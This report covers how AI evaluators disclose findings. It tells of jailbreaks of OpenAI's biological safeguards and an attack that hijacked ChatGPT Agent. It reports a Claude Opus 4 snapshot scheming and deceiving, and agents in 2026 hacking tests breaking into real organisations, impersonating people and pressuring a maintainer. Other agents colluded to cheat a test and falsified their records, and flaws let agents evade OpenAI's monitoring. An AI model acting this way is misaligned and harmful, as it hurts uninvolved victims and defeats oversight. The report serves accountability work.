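CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer for its user, followed this order closely. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product and continued to test it after its release in July 2025. CAISI found two flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more work, it found an attack that succeeded about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer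 systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user was logged in to. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI published its account on 12 September.

This case is close to ideal because CAISI had only one company to tell, and the company's engineers could fix the flaws quickly. Even so, if CAISI had stopped investigating after its first analysis, OpenAI might have heard only about two apparently harmless bugs and given them a low priority.

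UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was much messier. From May 2025, it looked for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change its products, while others led it to change how it enforced its rules or retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous content. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI tested each new version. Because there were so many partial repairs, there was no obvious point at which the problem was solved and the findings were safe to publish.

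By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. The testers also had help that a criminal would lack. For example, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and OpenAI had turned off account bans for them. Readers who heard only that UK AISI had found a dozen weaknesses would probably be too worried, while those who heard only about the improvement might not realise that determined experts could still get through.

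The company whose safeguards had failed wrote this account, and both NIST and UK AISI referred readers to it. UK AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help companies strengthen their security, and it does not list informing the public as a purpose.

### The 90-day aim

Outsiders who find a flaw without being invited to look for one have fewer assurances. In an older version of its disclosure policy, OpenAI asked security researchers to report a flaw within 24 hours and allow up to 10 business days for confirmation. Researchers had to keep the details secret until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

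OpenAI aimed to give permission to publish within 90 days, but its policy didn't let researchers publish after that without it. Many software researchers instead give a company a fixed period and then publish whether or not it has repaired the flaw, which gives the company a strong reason to hurry. OpenAI's policy also denied safe harbour to anyone who reported a flaw "under threat of full disclosure". OpenAI presumably wanted to deter extortion, but a researcher who asked for no money and only announced a publication date could arguably lose protection too.

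More recent rules are less specific. A shorter version of OpenAI's policy leaves out the 90-day aim and refers researchers to its bug bounty programme, which pays for useful reports. In a separate policy on cataloguing software flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep quiet while it works on a fix and promises to agree a timeline with them afterwards. Neither policy specifies how long researchers might have to stay quiet.

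These rules also don't suit someone who has found a jailbreak. The older policy covered OpenAI's internet-facing systems and cloud infrastructure, while the cataloguing policy expressly excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems that don't count as security flaws, but ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported that it also generally excluded jailbreaks, with possible exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm. OpenAI occasionally ran private programmes on subjects such as biological risk, which researchers had to apply to join. Someone who finds a dangerous biological jailbreak may therefore need time to work out where to report it.

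### Reaching every affected developer

OpenAI's older policy also told researchers to discuss a flaw only through its own reporting address. That keeps the details from spreading, but a rival with the same weakness may not hear about it unless OpenAI passes on the warning. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher who wanted to warn everyone had to fill in a separate form for each, with anywhere from seven to 53 questions. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

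Proposals for a shared system were circulating by 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended coordination centres that would forward reports according to their labels. For instance, Meta could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to every report with cybersecurity implications. FLARE-AI, which builds on work that Longpre and others published in 2025, is an attempt to make a similar system practical.

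A person using FLARE-AI first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the ordinary process stops and the user gets advice on contacting the right authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Everyone else can complete a report with as few as six answers. The software puts the report into a standard format and suggests recipients, such as the developers of the affected models, CERT and public databases of AI incidents. The user chooses which of them receive it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default.

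Sending one report to ten developers quickly gives them all a chance to act, but ten organisations then hold a working attack, and the method stays dangerous until the slowest of them has fixed its product. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about unfixed flaws could attract attackers. A cautious reporter could send a short warning first and give the method only to developers who ask for it through a secure channel.

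It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It would do little to help an evaluator whose NDA covers the flaw.

### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic published a finding by Apollo, an outside evaluator, about deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Apollo's conclusion that, where deception was useful, the snapshot "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model". The advice covered use inside Anthropic as well as public release. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming.

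The warning appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the finished model in May. In it, Anthropic said it had also seen much the same behaviour. It attributed Apollo's results mostly to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a problem Anthropic had not yet addressed when Apollo ran its tests. Fortune (2025) reported the warning two days after the launch and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing safety documents late or not at all.

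Anthropic deserves credit for printing Apollo's sentence, even though the finding was very embarrassing and concerned a snapshot that customers would never use. Under terms like those in OpenAI's contract excerpts, Apollo could not have published the result without permission. Publishing it revealed almost nothing that a criminal could use.

Still, readers learned of the warning only at launch, although Apollo had also advised against internal use, which could have started much earlier. They also had to take Anthropic's word that the finished model was better in this respect. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor found it strange that Anthropic hadn't hired Apollo again to test the final version, but thought that companies which admitted no such risks were far worse. Both points seem fair. Even a short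 second test by Apollo would have been much stronger evidence than Anthropic's explanation.

### When "hazardous" means "embarrassing"

All of this guidance lets someone withhold information because it is dangerous, and a developer could misuse that permission to hide bad news. This concern is reasonable given the corporate precedents that McCaslin and colleagues cite: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Safeguard failures are especially open to abuse because they are nearly always both hazardous and embarrassing. A developer can have a good reason to withhold the method used to bypass a safeguard and also want to hide that the safeguard failed.

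One response is to let an independent party read what the developer removed, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report and as STREAM recommends. This works well if the reviewer can describe the cuts in public and object to them, but less well if the developer chooses the reviewer, who may hope to be chosen again. The reviewer can also judge only what someone wrote down, so there is no redaction to ask about if the developer never ran a test or if it asked the evaluator to leave a subject out of the assignment.

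The Canadian institute's separate versions for different audiences offer another check. A government institute with the full report could notice that the public version was misleading, and it might have experts who can tell whether a detail is dangerous. But it also depends on developers for access to future models, and it may have promised to keep the report confidential. If it can't correct the public version, the public learns only that someone in government has read a fuller one.

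The developer should have to meet a higher standard to remove a result than to remove a method, because an attacker can rarely do much with the fact that a model failed 12 tests out of 100, while the prompts that made it fail could be very useful. Some results are exceptions, since news of an unrepaired weakness can tell attackers where to look. That danger usually ends when the developer repairs the flaw, so a report could state why each result is missing and when someone will reconsider publishing it. A developer hiding a result only because it is embarrassing would find it difficult to suggest a date.

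## Summer 2026: tests that breached real systems, and the investigations that followed

In summer 2026, it emerged that several tests of models' hacking skills had reached real organisations that had no part in them, and that some of the models had broken in. The testers now had obligations to people who had never signed a contract with them and didn't know that a test was under way. Most guidance on dangerous findings, by contrast, assumes that the test itself is harmless and that the risk begins with publication.

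Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. The case prompted Anthropic to begin searching its old test records for similar incidents two days later.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six involved a test environment supplied by Irregular, in which Claude's task was to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected.

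In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 released malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, and it got into the infrastructure of a security company that owned one of them. In the last run, an internal research model compromised a third company's application. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models, which were off for these tests, would have blocked all of these actions.

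The research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised this in its written reasoning in all four runs, but carried on. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Evaluators can't rely on a model to stop in time, since even the research model had broken in before it stopped.

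A random check would probably have missed the breaches, since a sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six in which they occurred. Anthropic found all three incidents by the second day of its review because it was looking for internet access. According to Anthropic, neither company had known about the open connection before then, although the earliest breaches dated from April.

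Models from Meta and Google also reached real organisations during tests by Irregular. The Google case happened in May but was confirmed only in September, after a press report.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's case was different because the institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two simulated networks by testing seven models on them, in 122 runs total. The institute also turned off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to know what the models could do at their best.

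In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of the actions came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. In the most serious sequence, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

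UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been active since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

The institute acknowledged that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also acknowledged that in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the institute's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

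UK AISI also presents the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". That is hard to accept, because the evaluation was not under control when an agent began deceiving strangers. The software developer Simon Willison wrote more bluntly on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

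### Who found out, and when

Cyber Daily reports that UK AISI made its announcement on 4 August, a week after detecting the problem. The table compares the cases.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Notice to those affected | Notice to an authority | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations (Irregular's environment) | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached by 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
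| Meta (Irregular's test) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date not established |
| Google (Irregular's test) | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |
| UK AISI, 10 of 122 runs | 25–28 July | UK AISI's security team, 28 July | GitHub, which hosted the software project, before 4 August; other dates unknown | Part of government itself; notice to any other body unknown | 4 August |

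The column on authorities has the fewest entries. Neither Anthropic's account nor UK AISI's announcement mentions notifying a regulator, the police or a cybersecurity agency. That isn't evidence that anyone broke the law, since legal duties to report vary from place to place. But an authority that learns of such a case from the news can't help to trace the victims or warn others until the story is published.

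Anthropic told the affected organisations before the public, which is the right order. It identified the breaches on a Friday and sent its notices the following Monday, at least 88 days after the earliest attack. The weekend added little to that delay, but Claude had taken credentials in some of these attacks, and their owners could not change them until they knew.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, and would probably never have found out if Anthropic had fixed the connection and kept quiet. Secrecy is much more serious here than in a dispute over a benchmark score, where a reader who doubts the score knows to ask for the method.

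### What an evaluator owes a stranger

Anthropic found its own cases, so Irregular did not have to choose between its client and the victims. Another evaluator might have to choose if, for example, it discovered that an unreleased model had taken passwords from a small delivery company during a test, and its NDA covered everything it learned during the work.

The delivery company needs to know when the intruder entered, which accounts and files it touched, how to shut it out, and who to call with questions. It doesn't need to know which model was involved, who made it or when it will go on sale, so an evaluator could usually give a useful warning and keep nearly all of its client's secrets.

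Even so, warning a member of the public harmed by a test might break the evaluator's contract. The contract excerpts OpenAI published contained no exception for such warnings, though the full contracts may have one. An evaluator that had to ask permission could wait days for an answer while the stolen passwords still worked.

A developer would have reasons to hesitate before notifying a victim. The first reading of a transcript may be wrong, and a false alarm is costly for a small business. The victim may guess the client's name, since few companies make such models. The notice could also serve as evidence in a lawsuit, so the developer's lawyers will want to see it. These are good reasons to check the facts quickly and word the notice carefully, but they don't justify silence, because each day's delay harms the victim, who had no say in the terms.

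The simplest solution is to settle this before testing starts. The contract could let the evaluator warn victims of its test within, say, 24 hours of confirming a breach, even if the developer hasn't replied. It could also name a body, such as CERT, to contact if a victim doesn't answer. One of the three victims in Anthropic's case had not answered by 30 July. UK AISI used a similar route when it worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had contacted.

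The evaluator's duty to the victim should continue after the warning. The test records now contain the victim's data, and the evaluator has no right to keep that data just because it is useful for research. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week but held back the others to protect the organisations the tests had harmed. Those organisations have signed no confidentiality agreement, so they are free to speak, and an evaluator shouldn't make its help conditional on their silence.

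### Who was responsible for containment

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Its account suggests that each company had a chance to prevent the breaches. Someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them, and either company could have read the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards.

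Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs to its processes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude is helpful, but it doesn't establish who had promised what, which would depend on a contract that is not public. Irregular said it was conducting its own investigation. In a statement in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it called for more carefully controlled test environments, promised a white paper, and argued that the discoveries demonstrated the need for rigorous testing. The discoveries do support that argument, but they are at least as much evidence that the testers needed better controls of their own.

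When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked that the test machines are cut off from outside networks. A sensible contract would require the organisation that runs the machines to show this before the first run, and the developer to see the evidence before supplying a model without its usual safeguards. Either should be able to stop the test at once. Under these terms, a developer couldn't blame its contractor for a network connection it had never asked about.

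UK AISI built and ran the test itself and chose to allow internet access, so neither clearer contracts nor a check on whether the connection was open would have helped. It needed limits on where the agents could go and real-time monitoring by a person or software. UK AISI has since promised both, and will require staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

Anthropic also made changes beyond its testing programme. By 1 September, it had temporarily halted some AI training, tightened its security and reorganised parts of the company, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both Anthropic and UK AISI said they planned to have METR, a small nonprofit, review what had happened. METR had by then begun investigating OpenAI, so under these plans it would examine all three organisations.

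Outside review was useful partly because many people no longer trusted the testers' accounts of what had happened. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had argued in late July for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that a full investigation would trace the behaviour to the model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

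The Hugging Face investigation was of the narrower kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

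They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed, and set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July.

Under those limits, the investigators could not examine two things OpenAI had publicly reported: its agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their compromise of more of its infrastructure after 13 July. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The report was therefore much more useful for understanding what had happened in one week of July than for judging whether it would happen again.

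Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test would score them, so that they could cheat.

### How the evidence grew

The investigators had planned a single visit of about two days. They began with around 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more, along with the full contents of the main message board late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this material.

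On 3 August they told OpenAI it could either supply a much broader set of records or have them go ahead with what they had and tell readers plainly how incomplete it was. OpenAI chose the second because collecting everything would take too long, and it invited them back to ask questions. During that visit they took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They could trace only three of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

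OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back a third time. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for another six. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The last visit changed METR's findings and its confidence in them. METR learned only on that visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which happened in about 7% of the transcripts. A report published after the first visit would have missed this and would have been based on less than a third of the evidence.

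OpenAI deserves credit for going back for more data during a busy month. The investigators also had some leverage. They had reserved the right to describe the scope of their work, and publishing a warning that they had seen only a minority of the evidence would have made the investigation less convincing.

The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Anthropic, by contrast, was discussing a review in which METR would be able to query the models. The investigators also couldn't retrieve records directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so METR couldn't entirely rule out that the agents had altered the board.

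### AI agents as investigators

The evidence included roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words and word fragments long, which was more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis because about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on it. METR warns that it could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied, though it noticed no case of this. It did find ordinary mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain.

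The analysis agents also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

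METR thinks a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says no one could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That seems right, and it means some parts of the report are better supported than others. The investigators used traced samples to test whether their transcripts were complete, and OpenAI had checked the earlier figure. The anecdotes about what agents were thinking are weaker evidence because AI agents selected and summarised many of them, and the investigators couldn't always read enough of the transcript to check.

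Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its most sensitive records to a competitor.

### The terms on redaction

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text says so.

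If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe the gap, METR would have had to change this sentence, and readers would have known that something was missing. METR had included much the same statement in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

Many of the cuts are visible in the text. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. That context is plausibly a trade secret, but an outside expert would want it when working out why the model behaved as it did.

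Changes of tone are harder to see, because readers can't tell which sentences were originally sharper. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and METR says it edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

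That footnote is the most direct evidence so far that evaluators' wish to preserve access influences what they write. It does not show that METR hid a finding, and METR's reasoning is defensible, since a harsher report might lead a company to refuse an outside investigation next time. But the public needs to know about the most serious incidents, and companies would be most reluctant to let outsiders investigate those.

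In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested making it compulsory for incidents above a certain severity. That would remove the worry in METR's footnote, because companies would be required to accept these investigations and wouldn't need encouragement.

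OpenAI did not control everything the investigators said. On the same day, it published its own account, which they had neither seen beforehand nor vouched for. That week one of them also wrote a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot". The terms evidently allowed them to give opinions once the facts were public.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

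METR and Redwood did another job at OpenAI during the same weeks, under much tighter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

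The reviewers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. The earlier Hugging Face report came out ten days after the investigators' last visit.

There was good reason to publish less this time, because a detailed account of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone, or some future agent, get around it. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, were describing an attack that was over. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, adds that the two organisations had never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

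None of this explains the rule on redactions, which let OpenAI remove sensitive information from the summary and barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary is complete or missing its most important point. A statement like the one on the Hugging Face report would have settled this in a sentence without helping an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations, and other evaluators were by then negotiating their own terms for working inside OpenAI.

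OpenAI also said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was actually using. METR and Redwood had not verified this, and they told readers so. UK AISI's repeated tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 show why fixes are worth retesting. In this case, the two researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

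## Autumn 2026: evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until September 2026, outside evaluators usually entered a company for a single test or investigation and then left. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged developers to slow the improvement of their models and called for longer stays by evaluators embedded at the leading companies. He named METR as a suitable evaluator, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do so too.

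Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase specifies who decides whether a sentence reveals a trade secret, and the companies and evaluators spent much of the next month arguing about that.

### From the pledges to the negotiations

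OpenAI set out its own terms on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles for carrying it out. The first area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a developer is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or using it internally. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence. OpenAI wanted outsiders to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether its training methods reward deception, and whether its teams followed the conditions in the safety case.

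OpenAI also wanted outsiders to attack its safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work, and to test how its agents handle access controls under realistic conditions. Under its principles, the evaluator and developer agree on scope and access before testing starts. Evaluators disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. The developer can protect sensitive information, request redactions and take time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it.

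That last provision comes from coordinated disclosure, and it makes good sense for a working jailbreak but less for a finding that a team ignored its own safety case. No attacker could exploit that finding, so a delay would mainly help the company prepare its response.

Evaluators had issued their own minimum conditions that month, in the open letter that said embedded evaluators should not do significant other business with AI companies. By mid-October more than 200 researchers had signed it, about twice the earlier number. The signatories agreed with OpenAI that evaluators should control their findings, but also wanted broad access and protection from retaliation.

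Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was a poor match for what the letter described. In September it named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already had commercial ties to Anthropic. The planned work included testing models, attacking them and checking whether they behave as intended. Faculty may be very good at this, but if Accenture makes money when clients adopt Claude, an alarming report could reduce its sales even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When Anthropic announced the choice, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

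In mid-October, Reuters published an account of the private talks, which The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

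Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, because evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

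OpenAI described its practice too generously. The Straits Times reported that the terms of METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system did not let the two groups independently disclose redactions. They had agreed to those terms months earlier, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since, but the review was an exception to what OpenAI called standard.

The accounts of the talks come from unnamed people, one of whom said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. But the reported demands are plausible. Reuters had seen a model-testing contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, much like OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. Both companies were also seeking valuations above a trillion dollars in possible stock-market listings, which gave them more reason than usual to protect trade secrets and avoid embarrassment.

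On 14 October, METR put forward its own proposals, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Under these proposals, a company could still keep a training method secret, but readers would know that something was missing.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its answer the next day. NDTV, which carried the Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that the company was developing:

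- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- Those in the third have employee-level access and similar rights to publish.

SecureBio was in the first tier. Its task was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A right to redact hazardous detail would have provided all the caution the subject calls for.

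Anthropic's argument that new evaluators need a period of supervision also applies poorly to SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. That could be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic during the review that will decide whether it gets that access and freedom.

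METR was the only organization in the third tier. Six of its employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR could write about risks, incidents and Anthropic's safety practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's conclusions.

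The six could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, lists the same three categories as examples of what Anthropic could remove from METR's reports. The overlap makes sense if the redaction right is mainly meant to catch secrets that METR comes across by accident, for instance when a researcher mentions a design feature in conversation. CNA gives the architecture category as "certain model architecture details", which is narrower but doesn't specify which details.

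METR could say publicly what kind of information Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the removal, as long as it didn't reveal the information itself. This is a much stronger right than being allowed to say that redactions exist. If Anthropic removed an embarrassing paragraph by claiming it was about architecture, METR could tell readers that it wasn't. Anthropic would then have to defend the cut or restore the text.

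Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the balance of power, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or remove them if it dislikes their report. Anthropic invited METR and has made no public promise to keep it for a fixed period. Faculty and the other evaluators were at an earlier stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

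### A first look at redactions in practice

Three weeks later, on 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic that it had not produced under these terms. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had been working on it since 12 August. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said it was separate from the new programme for embedded evaluators. The report is still the best available evidence of what happens when an evaluator gets deep access and the developer keeps a broad right to redact.

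METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and a forecast for a future model. METR also conducted about 15 staff interviews on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to share data it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

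The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and said that the public had to "rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Readers could still see, for example, that Anthropic employees in informal polls estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered that figure very weak evidence.

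McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The roadmap argument has some force, because a technique that doubles the speed of one company's research could do the same for its rivals. But the same argument could justify hiding nearly any evidence about rapid progress. A second independent reviewer with the full text could have checked METR's reasoning without helping a competitor.

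To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. METR had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic evidently redacted evidence here, but not the unwelcome conclusion.

The report also shows why results on unreleased models matter. In the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's benchmark estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR knew three of them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which were not Anthropic's internal codenames. With this modest precaution, Anthropic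 could let the public see a trend that was only partly visible in its released models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions were worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report, though he would have liked fewer. That seems a fair judgement of a voluntary investigation, but METR's terms of 15 October suggest that Anthropic can accept more disclosure. The reported grounds for redacting work in the third tier do not include the risk of helping competitors go faster. If Anthropic keeps to those grounds, METR should be able to publish much more of the same kind of evidence next time. If Anthropic interprets "model architecture" broadly enough to cover whatever drives its progress, METR can object in public.

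### OpenAI's four pilots

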